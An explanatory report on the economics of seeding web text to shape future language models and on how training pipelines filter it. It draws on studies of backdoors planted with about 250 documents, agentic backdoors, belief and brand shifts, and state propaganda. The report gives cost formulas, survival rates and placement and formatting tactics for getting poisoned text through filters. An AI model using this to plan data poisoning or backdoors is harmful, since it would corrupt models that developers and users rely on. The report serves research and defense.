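# The economics of seeding AI training data and defending against it

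## What is corpus seeding, and what stands in its way?

Corpus seeding is publishing web text in order to change AI models that developers will train later. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the public web. Anyone can add to the public web, so a company that wants a future chatbot to recommend its product can publish text and hope that it ends up in the collection. People who do this are seeders, and the developers and data providers who try to keep seeded text from shaping a model are defenders. Seeding aims to change what a model learns, unlike attempts to influence retrieval, the web search that many chatbots run while answering.

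Commercial seeders want models to name their brand when a customer asks for advice. The marketing agency Seer Interactive, in *How to Get Your Brand in ChatGPT's Training Data*, tells them to settle on standard phrases and place them in the sources models learn from, which the analytics firm Similarweb calls "LLM seeding". State seeders want models to repeat a government's version of events. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's research lab DFRLab judges that one such effort, the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites, is almost certainly aimed at language models. Activist seeders want to spoil the data. AdNews, in *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), described a Reddit community about poisoning AI data that gathered 46,000 followers in about eight months. Others write about kind and trustworthy AI, hoping that future models will turn out that way.

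One state campaign is unusually well documented. Israel hired Clock Tower X, the firm of former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, to produce "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The firm has set up at least 11 sites, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Israel funds front websites*, and each carries a notice that it publishes on behalf of the State of Israel. The contract is worth $46.5 million, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), and most of the sites draw a few hundred human visitors a month. The campaign's effectiveness is disputed. Parscale's team claimed success but gave no data, and disinformation experts who reviewed an analysis by the news outlet Drop Site thought the campaign was working. The Washington Examiner, however, could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites.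 That test mainly measures retrieval, since a model can absorb a claim without citing its source.

### From web page to trained model

Models read text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words; 225 English words make about 300 tokens. A document is a single text, usually a web page, and a corpus is the whole collection a developer trains on. Corpora now run to trillions of tokens. Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) offer an open corpus of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, probably the largest of its kind, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens for a mid-sized model.

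Few developers describe how they turn web pages into a training corpus. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. For 27 of these, the developers published the finished model but little about how they made it. Of those 27, 23 met the audit's standard for stating corpus size, but only five met it for explaining how the developers acquired the text, and none gave an adequate breakdown by type of content. The audit did not cover fully closed models. The best view of the process therefore comes from open projects, especially Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code for every stage.

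Suppose a kettle manufacturer writes a 600-word article arguing that its kettle outlasts every rival, and publishes it on a new website as an independent review. The table shows how many web documents remain after each step described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

| Step | What would remove the kettle article | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | No visit from the crawler, or no readable text | 252.6 billion |
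| Rule and language filters | A blocklisted address, extreme length, too many symbols, repetition, spam phrases, no English | 38.8 billion |
| Deduplication | The same or nearly the same text elsewhere | 9.7 billion |
| Quality scoring and mixing | A low score, or a topic the developer wants less of | 3.15 billion |
| Selection for midtraining | A score short of the top tiers | 18.3 million |

**Crawl.** A crawler is a program that follows links and saves copies of pages. Olmo 3 relies on Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. The site's owner decides how pages are built and whether to admit crawlers, while the archive's operator decides which pages the crawler fetches. Web design can determine whether an article is archived. DFRLab looked up the sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that redistribute state media, and found only empty page shells in the archive,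 because the articles load through scripts that Common Crawl does not run. Pravda's English site publishes a machine-readable directory of its pages, and its archived articles rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later, still a tiny number compared with the two billion or so items in a single monthly crawl. A page must also be crawled before the model developer's cutoff date, which was December 31, 2024, for Olmo 3, released in late 2025.

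**Text extraction.** The model's developer controls this step and those that follow. Software strips out menus, footers and advertisements and keeps the main text. An article on its own page should come through, but text that a seeder places on other people's pages is less likely to. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated inserting reader comments and found that 72% survived this step. They found no text ads in more than a million ad slots on archived pages, because ad networks fill those slots only when a browser opens the page.

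**Rule and language filters.** Most of these rules check the text of a single document, but the blocklist checks the web address, so one listing can remove every article on the manufacturer's site. Such lists catch a modest share of the web. In a second pipeline, *CuraWeb* (2026), the blocklist cut 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion.

**Deduplication.** The Olmo team removes exact copies, then near copies, then long passages that recur across documents. It keeps the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near copies. A thousand postings of the kettle article would therefore count about as much as one. Earlier research found that widely copied documents tend to be better than average, but a developer who used the number of copies as a sign of quality would reward a seeder for copying. The Olmo team discards that signal to get a clean base.

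An original article has a better chance of surviving than the roughly 4% suggested by the table's fall from 252.6 billion to 9.7 billion. Much of that loss consists of copies, including repeat visits to the same page, and the developer keeps one copy of each text.

**Quality scoring.** The team sorts documents into 24 topics and runs a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document by how closely it resembles text the team considers good. The good examples were mostly instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations, and the bad examples were a sample of web text. Because the classifier measures only this resemblance, false claims can get through. In one simulation by Graf and colleagues, a page passed comfortably even though it contained a comment asserting that gravity does not exist in Australia.

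**Mixing.** The team then chose how much of each topic to include. It trained many small models on different blends, measured them on standard tests and used the results to estimate the best blend. This sharply raised the share of science and software, which doesn't help a kettle review. Within a topic, the team gives more weight to text that scores better. In its own example, it drops the bottom 40% and repeats the top 5% seven times.

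**Pretraining**, the first and largest training stage, produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. The kettle article is about 800 tokens in a mix of 5.93 trillion, or one part in seven billion. Even if the article is in the mix, the model may not train on it. The team stopped training its larger model at 5.5 trillion tokens, so about 7% of the mix went unused.

**Midtraining** is a shorter stage that follows, using selected text, 100 billion tokens in this case. Synthetic mathematics, code, and questions and answers make up most of the text, and general web pages make up 22.5%. Other developers also select text a second time. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 10 trillion tokens, then filtering the same corpus again at a much higher threshold and training on 1 trillion more.

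In **post-training**, the final stage, the developer turns the base model into an assistant using chosen examples, preferences between answers, and tasks that earn rewards. The model has already been trained on the article by then, so the developer can only use further training to counteract its effect.

Real campaigns have failed somewhere along this route, though it is hard to tell where. DFRLab tested whether a large base model from Meta would complete known articles when given their openings. The model reproduced almost word for word a story by the Russian broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, even though nearly 10,000 of the site's pages had been archived. DFRLab concludes that archived text is not necessarily used in training.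 This is true in general, but the test is weak evidence in any one case, because models learn from much text that they cannot reproduce.

### Three aims

How much text has to get through depends on what the seeder wants to change.

A backdoor is a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Few other documents in the corpus are likely to contain the trigger, so almost nothing counteracts the seeded ones. Graf and colleagues cite experiments in which about 250 seeded documents were enough to create a backdoor.

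A belief shift changes what a model asserts or prefers on some subject, without needing a trigger. The seeded text has to compete with everything else in the corpus on that subject. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on ordinary web text plus a small amount of invented questions and answers that favored one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model gave the favored company's version of a sentence the higher probability. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without seeded text and 63.7% of the time when seeded text made up 0.001% of tokens. That share equals about 650 kettle articles in a training run of that size, and would equal about 74,000 in the Olmo 3 mix.

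The most text has gone into changing a persona, meaning the character and dispositions a model shows when it acts as an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had other AI models write some 7.5 million documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These made up about 1% of the tokens used to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. On test questions that offered a good and a bad course of action, the base model's rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, and it fell about as far on questions that none of the documents had covered. This is the main experimental support for people who write to make AI safer. But the team put its documents straight into the training data, so they didn't have to be collected by a crawler or pass a filter, and filling 1% of the Olmo 3 mix would take 74 million kettle articles. A smaller share may be enough,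 though, since 1% is simply what the team chose.

### What a seeder pays

The number of documents needed and the odds of getting each one through combine into a simple cost. Let *n* be the number of seeded documents that must reach the corpus, *p* the inclusion probability (the chance that a published document ends up there), *c* the cost of publishing one document, and *R* whatever the seeder spends on reputation, such as an established web address or account. Then:

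**cost = (n ÷ p) × c + R**

Graf and colleagues supply the first part, n ÷ p, and calculate *p* for comments on other people's pages. They multiply the share of web pages with comments (3.4%), the share of comments that survive text extraction (71.9%) and the share of those that pass the filters (5.5%) to get 0.13%. At that rate, a seeder would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Both figures assume pages picked at random from the web, most of which have no comments. A comment already on a page has about a 4% chance of surviving extraction and filtering.

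Post-training then takes its cut. If *E* is the change in the base model and *s* the fraction of it that remains in the finished assistant, the cost per unit of influence is:

**cost ÷ (E × s)**

In the kettle example, with invented prices, the manufacturer needs 650 articles in the corpus, and each one it publishes has a 5% chance of getting in. It must therefore publish 13,000 articles, which at $1 each, plus $5,000 for reputation, costs $18,000. If its articles worked as well as the seeded text of Graf and colleagues, the base model would shift by 11.2 percentage points, at about $1,600 a point. But in their largest model only 2.3 points remained after post-training, which raises the price to about $7,800 a point. Post-training does not always remove so much of the effect. In the persona experiment, the seeded model made 36 points fewer bad choices than the ordinary one before post-training,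 and still 25 points fewer afterwards, when both had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The terms also affect each other. Money spent on reputation may raise *p*, and deduplication raises *c* because the seeder must pay for 13,000 different articles instead of one text and 12,999 copies, which would have been nearly free. *p* is also an average, so it hides a lot of risk. If all 13,000 articles are on one website and that site goes on a blocklist, the manufacturer has spent its $18,000 and has nothing in the corpus.

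## How many seeded documents does it take to change a model?

The kettle manufacturer's bill depends on how much the dose, the amount of seeded text a model trains on, must grow with the corpus. If a fixed number of articles is enough, the 650 in the example will work in a corpus of any size. If the articles must make up a fixed share of the corpus, the manufacturer needs 74,000 in the Olmo 3 mix, and more every time developers enlarge their corpora.

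### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many seeded documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. It trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. It placed 100, 250 or 500 seeded documents at random in each corpus and trained three models for each combination.

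The seeded documents trained the model to write gibberish when a certain trigger appeared in its input. The researchers compared the perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, of the model's output with and without the trigger. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but models trained with 100 documents did not learn the backdoor.

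The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the share fell by a factor of more than 20, the effect stayed about the same. The backdoor also emerged at a similar stage of each run, after the model had trained on a similar number of seeded documents.

A fixed number of seeded documents can be enough because of how training works. The training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of text. A batch containing a seeded document strengthens the link between the trigger and the gibberish, and ordinary text does little to weaken that link because it rarely contains the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which can make up for any dilution. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text help separate these explanations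 because they vary the clean text while the model stays the same size. The fourfold difference in clean text had little effect on the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of experiments. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. The number of seeded documents the model had trained on still predicted whether the attack succeeded when they varied the share of seeded text from 0.1% to 5%. Seeded documents had less effect when many of them fell into the same batch. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on seeded text, and that putting more of it into one adjustment is a poor substitute. The number of seeded examples also mattered most when the team added a backdoor to a finished assistant, even as it raised the number of clean examples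 from 1,000 to 100,000.

The effect can fade. Once the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, the team trained the model on clean text alone for at least another 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate then fell slowly, at a speed that varied with how the team had mixed in the seeded text. The team tried only three mixtures, too few to show which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

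The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other behaviors, models or corpora. Both behaviors are simple enough to measure in a base model, and the team did not test whether either survives post-training. Its largest model is far smaller than today's frontier models, and no model in the main experiment trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas developers often use many more. The corpora were also small, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43. Applying the result to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a realistic size today, means extrapolating by a further factor of 58.

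### What a fixed share would cost

The table shows several doses for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, with seeded documents of 1,680 tokens each. The last column uses the invented figures from the kettle example, $1 per document and a 5% chance of inclusion, and excludes spending on reputation.

| Dose | Seeded tokens | Documents in the corpus | Cost of publishing enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 420,000 | 250 | $5,000 |
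| 0.001% of tokens | 150 million | 89,000 | $1.8 million |
| 0.1% of tokens | 15 billion | 9 million | $180 million |
| 1% of tokens | 150 billion | 89 million | $1.8 billion |

The percentages are doses that researchers chose for experiments, and nobody has shown that any of them is a threshold. The lowest dose Graf and colleagues tried was 0.001%. The 0.1% figure comes from earlier work on backdoors, and 1% is roughly the dose in Tice and colleagues' persona experiment. Smaller shares might also work. There is better evidence that 250 documents is near a threshold, since 100 documents failed, but only for one behavior.

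The roughly 40,000 archived articles from Pravda's English site, before any filtering, are 160 times the 250 documents in the first row and less than half of the 89,000 in the second.

Which rule holds also determines whether growth in the training corpus helps developers or seeders. If a seeder needs a fixed share of the corpus, each doubling of the corpus doubles the seeder's costs, and developers get that protection free as they scale up. If a fixed count is enough, the seeder's costs stay the same while the developer takes in text from more places where a seeder can publish.

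### Behaviors that need more

The newest scaling test suggests that 250 documents are too few for a more complicated backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that issue commands to a computer. The seeded documents were meant to make the agent take a harmful action when a trigger appeared. With 250 documents, the finished agents never took that action at any of the three sizes, even though the team tried each prompt 32 times and counted a single occurrence as a success.

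Document length explains little of the difference. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held roughly an eighth as much text as the 250 in the earlier study. But even 2,500 of them, with slightly more text than the earlier study's 250, produced the behavior on no more than 1.4% of prompts. The behavior is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and these models also went through post-training, which the gibberish models did not. The experiments cannot show which matters more.

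With 50,000 documents, the results were erratic. The smallest and largest models showed the behavior on about 1% of prompts, and the middle one on 21%. Each result came from a single run, and the corpora differed in size, so the results don't show where a threshold might be.

At a dose of 0.1%, or about half a million documents, the backdoor worked much better, and its success rate rose with model size. In one version of the experiment, it succeeded after post-training on 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. In another version, the rates were 2%, 4% and 11%. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the number and share of seeded documents were the same and only model size differed. This fairly directly supports the idea that larger models learn more from the same seeded text. These rates are averages, though, and chance had a large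 effect on individual runs. Three runs of the middle-sized model that differed only in their random starting points ranged from 24% to 84%.

Activists who want to spoil a model in general, with no trigger and no message, face a different relationship. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with varying shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

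**damage ≈ C × εᵃ**

Here *ε* is the corrupted share, and *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. Both changed with model size and during training.

The exponent *a* determines how quickly damage falls as corrupted data is diluted. The paper proves that if a model's best parameters shift smoothly as corruption increases, *a* should generally be 2, so a tenth of the corruption does a hundredth of the damage. The models trained in its experiments did not follow that rule. To explain why, the paper uses a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples contain much of the information. Its exponent is *q* ÷ (*q* + 2) when parameters and data grow in proportion, and 2 − 2 ÷ *q* when data is far more plentiful. A higher *q* means that extreme examples are rarer. If *q* is 4, a tenth of the corruption does about a fifth of the damage in the first case and a thirtieth in the second. Dilution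 helps the developer in both cases, but much less than the smooth theory predicts. The experiments did not measure backdoors or beliefs.

### Beliefs have competition

When a seeder tries to shift a model's beliefs about a subject, a larger crawl usually brings in more competing text on that subject. Success may therefore depend on the seeder's share of the text on that subject, which can be large even when its share of the corpus is tiny.

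*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) varied the share of false passages in the training data. The researchers took finished models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on passages about 52 general-knowledge subjects, written in styles from encyclopedia entry to forum post. Some passages gave the right answer and the rest gave a plausible wrong one, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the passages were false, 27–33% when half were false, and more than 55% when 90% or more were false. Answers often held steady through a long stretch of training, then flipped abruptly.

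Suppose a corpus already contains 2,000 articles about which kettles last longest. A kettle manufacturer would need to add 222 articles to supply a tenth of the total, 2,000 to supply half and 18,000 to supply nine-tenths. On a subject that few people write about, the same shares would take far fewer articles.

*Layer of Truth* found that concrete, widely known facts shifted more than specialized ones. This fits the account above badly, because the well-known facts must have appeared many times in the models' original training. The added training came last and contained only passages on the tested subjects, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a few false articles scattered among trillions of tokens. The exact percentages probably do not apply to that case.

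Models also need more documents to accept a less plausible claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gave models extra training on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents that presented a false fact as true. Models typically began to treat the claim as true somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Variety mattered for far-fetched claims. For one of them, a score for belief in open-ended answers fell from 80% to 50% when the team repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same total amount of training. A seeder with an implausible message therefore has to pay for original text even if no developer removes duplicates.

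*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence on real propaganda. It traces state-coordinated media from open training corpora to the answers of commercial chatbots. To test cause and effect, the team further pretrained copies of a 13-billion-parameter Meta model, each on one of three collections: news scripted by the Chinese state, other state-controlled media, or general web text. They then compared each copy's answers with those of a version without the extra pretraining.

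After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more pro-government answer in about 80% of comparisons, according to the project's online supplement, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*. With no effect, the figure would have been 50%. The questions were in Chinese and concerned China's leaders, institutions and politics. The shift also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

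General web text also made the answers more favorable, though by less. Some of the 80% therefore comes from the extra training itself, and comparing only with the untouched model would have overstated the propaganda's effect. The figure measures how often one answer was more favorable than the other, but not by how much.

The team audited commercial chatbots in 2023 and 2024, so those results describe old models. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since repeated a memorization test on newer ones. Given the first half of a phrase from state-coordinated media, the newer models supplied the rest substantially more often than the models in the original study did. Stronger models may absorb more from each document, but the newer models may also have trained on more copies of the phrases.

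### From a false answer to a false decision

Most of these experiments measure belief by asking a question or comparing answers. A manufacturer also wants the model to pick its kettle when a customer asks for help buying one. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested how far a false answer carries over into a decision.

In one experiment, eight models received further training on sentences that named the wrong capital for certain countries, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 added sentences per country. Each model had a matched control that started from the same point and received the same sentences in the same positions, but with the true capitals. Because both had the same amount of extra training, any difference between them should come from the false content.

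When the researchers compared the true and false capitals directly, the models preferred the false one in 96–100% of cases, so by this measure the seeding had succeeded almost completely. Its effect on decisions was modest. The researchers tested this with a guessing game in which the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four of eight cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one city. The rule chose the false capital only 3–21% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matched controls.

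Direct questions can also miss an effect. At half the dose, a model with 0.5 billion parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so those facts would have passed a factual check. But those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only about three games. The false text had weakened the model's preference for the true capitals enough to change some decisions, without reversing that preference.

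The false training data also caused errors that would not help a seeder. All eight models chose the true capital less often than their controls. One Google model's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it chose the false capital only 10 points more often, so most of its new errors were other cities. Similarly, a kettle manufacturer that seeds documents may steer some customers away from the best kettle and toward another competitor's instead of its own.

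These doses were enormous by the standards of a web corpus. In two of the small models, false documents made up about 35% of the tokens in the extra training. The game shows how a model's decisions can differ from its answers, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many web pages a seeder would need.

The second part of the study used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offenses, and had charged 24 with lighting fires on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model from the Qwen family on excerpts from the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, using the same amount of training each time. They then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, using prompts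 that mostly didn't mention arson.

Models trained on the false posts claimed that arson arrests had been made in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

A further experiment tested the number and the wording separately. When passages mentioned arrests for arson but gave the correct number, 24, models still repeated the arson claim in 58% of answers. They never made that claim after training on passages that gave the false number, 183, but described the charges accurately.

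With more training, the models mostly stopped repeating 183, which fell from 22 of 48 replies to three. But conclusions based on the number got worse. The researchers checked whether each reported count exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100, and wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86, because many models now reported 133. Part of this was general drift, since models trained on neutral text also ended with 68 of 96 wrong. Models trained on the corrected posts did best, with 48 wrong.

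The false excerpts totaled 4,500 tokens, less than the length of six kettle articles. But they made up 1.76% of the training run, which was only 256,000 tokens long and started from a finished model. We can't tell from this result whether six articles would have any effect in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

### Does the constant count hold for beliefs and personas?

Nobody appears to have repeated the 72-model experiment for beliefs, with the same seeded documents in increasingly large corpora. The brand-preference results of Graf and colleagues allow a rough check, because they tested several seeded shares in models that each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Their 65-million-parameter model, with a seeded share of 0.01%, trained on about 260,000 seeded tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. Their 709-million-parameter model, with a share of 0.001%, trained on about 280,000,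 and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The amounts of seeded text and the effects are close even though the shares differ tenfold, as we would expect if the number of seeded documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows.

If the pattern held at full scale, the kettle manufacturer would need closer to 650 articles than 74,000 to change the base model. The evidence for this is thin because the models were tiny and the corpora grew in step with them, and larger models are better able to learn from the seeded text. A developer who enlarges the corpus without enlarging the model might still dilute the effect.

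There is not even a rough check of this kind for personas. An AI's character looks more like a belief than a backdoor, since the web is full of essays, news and fiction about how AI systems behave, and seeded stories have to compete with all of it. Even if the number of documents needed were constant, changing a persona could still be expensive. Tice and colleagues used 7.5 million documents, and a seeder who needed that many would spend $150 million at the invented prices above.

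## How much seeded text survives crawling and filtering?

The number of documents a seeder must publish depends on the inclusion probability. The kettle example used an invented figure of 5%. For ordinary prose, researchers have measured rates from about 0.1% to 50%, depending on where the text appears, how it is formatted and which filters the developer uses.

### Comments on other people's pages

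The most detailed estimate comes from HalfLife, Graf and colleagues' method for text placed on pages the seeder does not own. They searched pages that Common Crawl saved in late 2025 for comment sections. In copies of those pages, they replaced a real comment with an invented one (37.5 words on average) and ran the result through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3. They posted nothing on live websites.

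The table is for a seeder who tries pages at random until 250 comments get through. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, that many documents planted a simple backdoor.

| Step | Share that survives | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Seeder tries a page | | 186,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,320 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,550 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,310 |
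| Page passes the language filters | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the extracted comments, and all the steps combined give the 0.13% and the roughly 190,000 pages mentioned earlier. But a seeder has no reason to try pages without comment sections, and software can skip them at almost no cost. So the more useful figure for a budget is the roughly 6,300 comments the seeder has to get onto pages that accept them.

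Even that estimate is probably too low, because the simulation starts with the comment already in place and so leaves out spam filters and moderators. If they removed nine comments in ten before the crawler arrived, the seeder would have to submit 63,000. The seeder would also often need an account, since only 23% of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues found let people post without one.

Comments are also much shorter than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments, which averaged 1,680 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. If the total amount of seeded text matters rather than the number of documents, the seeder needs 8,400 comments in the corpus and must place about 212,000. For the kettle manufacturer, matching the text in 650 articles would take 10,400 surviving comments, or about 263,000 placed ones. Comments are therefore a plausible way to plant something short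 and rare, but using them to make a case for a product would be laborious.

Better writing doesn't seem to help a comment survive much. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, and survival did not rise significantly. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not far above the 5.5% for altered pages. This is probably because the filters judge whole pages, and a short comment changes a page very little. Most of the losses in the table therefore depend on whether the host page is in English, how much clutter it has and how its main text scores.

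These rates come from a single pipeline whose filters anyone can download. Other developers use different crawlers and filters, and some buy crawled pages from private suppliers.

A seeder can easily pay to advertise on thousands of sites, but the ad slots are empty in Common Crawl's copies. A crawler that runs a page's scripts does little better. When Graf and colleagues tried one on 10,000 pages, most of the slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page whose text the crawler could not read. Another 6% contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. It was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code.

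### What has reached real archives

How much of a real campaign's text gets collected depends heavily on the crawler. Common Crawl's holdings from Pravda's English site have grown quickly, but DFRLab found that the site itself was growing much faster. The effect of those articles on models is unknown. DFRLab's article-completion test requires a large, publicly available base model. DFRLab chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its material.

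Of the older material, the model completed RT's article but nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of the Doppelgänger operation. It completed no Glassbridge articles either, because the archive held only empty pages for them. But Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases, which load without scripts. The model reproduced one almost word for word, in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary about the Iraq War. It also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from announcements linked to Glassbridge's public-relations firms.

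Repetition may explain this pattern better than site size. Common Crawl had archived the RT article repeatedly, and companies pay to distribute press releases so that many sites will carry the same text. The model may therefore have learned the CGTN release from somewhere other than Glassbridge. If the test mainly detects repetition, it could miss a seeder who published thousands of differently worded articles, even if those articles changed the model's answers.

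Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, followed text from activists' tools into a finished corpus. Some of these tools are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies fluent text and code with deliberate errors. The team found eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as sources of such text, and searched for them in six of Common Crawl's monthly crawls from 2026. Common Crawl had saved tool output from only three. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one loaded its text through scripts, one returned only "too many requests" errors, one contained ordinary blog pages, and one had no record in the archive.

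The three successful addresses supplied 564 distinct documents, or one in 21 million at about two billion items per crawl. Although 564 is more than 250, the comparison means little because these documents do not all train a model to give the same response to the same trigger. Most are incoherent tarpit pages, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain.

To see whether any had gone further, the team searched FineWeb, a public training corpus that the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. FineWeb covers crawls only up to June 2025, so the team looked for pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes that Common Crawl had saved earlier that year. The two crawls they searched contained 36 such pages, and one of them (2.8%) was in FineWeb. The team's reconstruction of the filters had predicted 3.0%. One page can't establish a rate, but it is some evidence that the simulated filtering resembles the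 actual filtering.

State media fares far better than tarpit pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages by state-controlled outlets from the FineWeb corpora. Much of this is presumably ordinary news written for human readers, not seeded text. But the volume suggests that a state publishing through an established news outlet may have little trouble with FineWeb's filters.

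### The same text, three sets of filters

Zhang and colleagues also ran several kinds of text through reconstructions of three public pipelines: FineWeb; C4, an older corpus from Google; and DCLM, a research project on selecting training data. The table gives the share of documents that survived each pipeline.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
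| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

To get 250 Poison Fountain documents into a corpus, a seeder would need about 500 archived documents under C4's rules and about 250,000 under DCLM's. The second number is very rough because it relies on a survival rate of 0.1%, which is a single document in this sample. The number needed therefore depends heavily on the pipeline, and the seeder usually does not know which one a developer will use.

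Poison Fountain's deliberately wrong text survived two of the three pipelines more often than random web pages did, partly because all three require English and only 28% of the random pages were in English. Genuine documentation is a more informative comparison, because Poison Fountain's text reads like technical documentation. None of the pipelines removed the text for being wrong. A rule about the makeup of words removed most of what the filters caught, and it removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate.

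A public pipeline for selecting code accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. This filtering barely changed the error rate. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code, and in 65.2% of the reviewed documents that passed.

Formatting, by contrast, could determine whether a page survived filtering. The team rebuilt one tarpit and altered its pages one feature at a time. In one pipeline, a single change could make a page that was almost certain to be kept almost certain to be removed, while the same change made no difference in another. A seeder can test text against public filters, but passing one is weak evidence that the text will pass another.

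### What quality classifiers reward

Rules of this kind remove the obvious junk. What a quality classifier rewards after that depends on the examples it learned from.

DCLM's classifier learned to tell good text from ordinary web pages. Its examples of good text came from OpenHermes, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Ettinger and colleagues used both sources for Olmo 3's classifier too. These choices make sense for a developer who wants a helpful assistant, but they favor any text that resembles a clear answer to a question.

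In *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, the team mixed questions from two standard AI tests into web text and scored everything with DCLM's classifier. Every test question landed in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that slice, each question would be about 20 times as likely to appear in training. The team was worried about test questions leaking into training data, but the classifier would also favor a seeder's article in a similar format.

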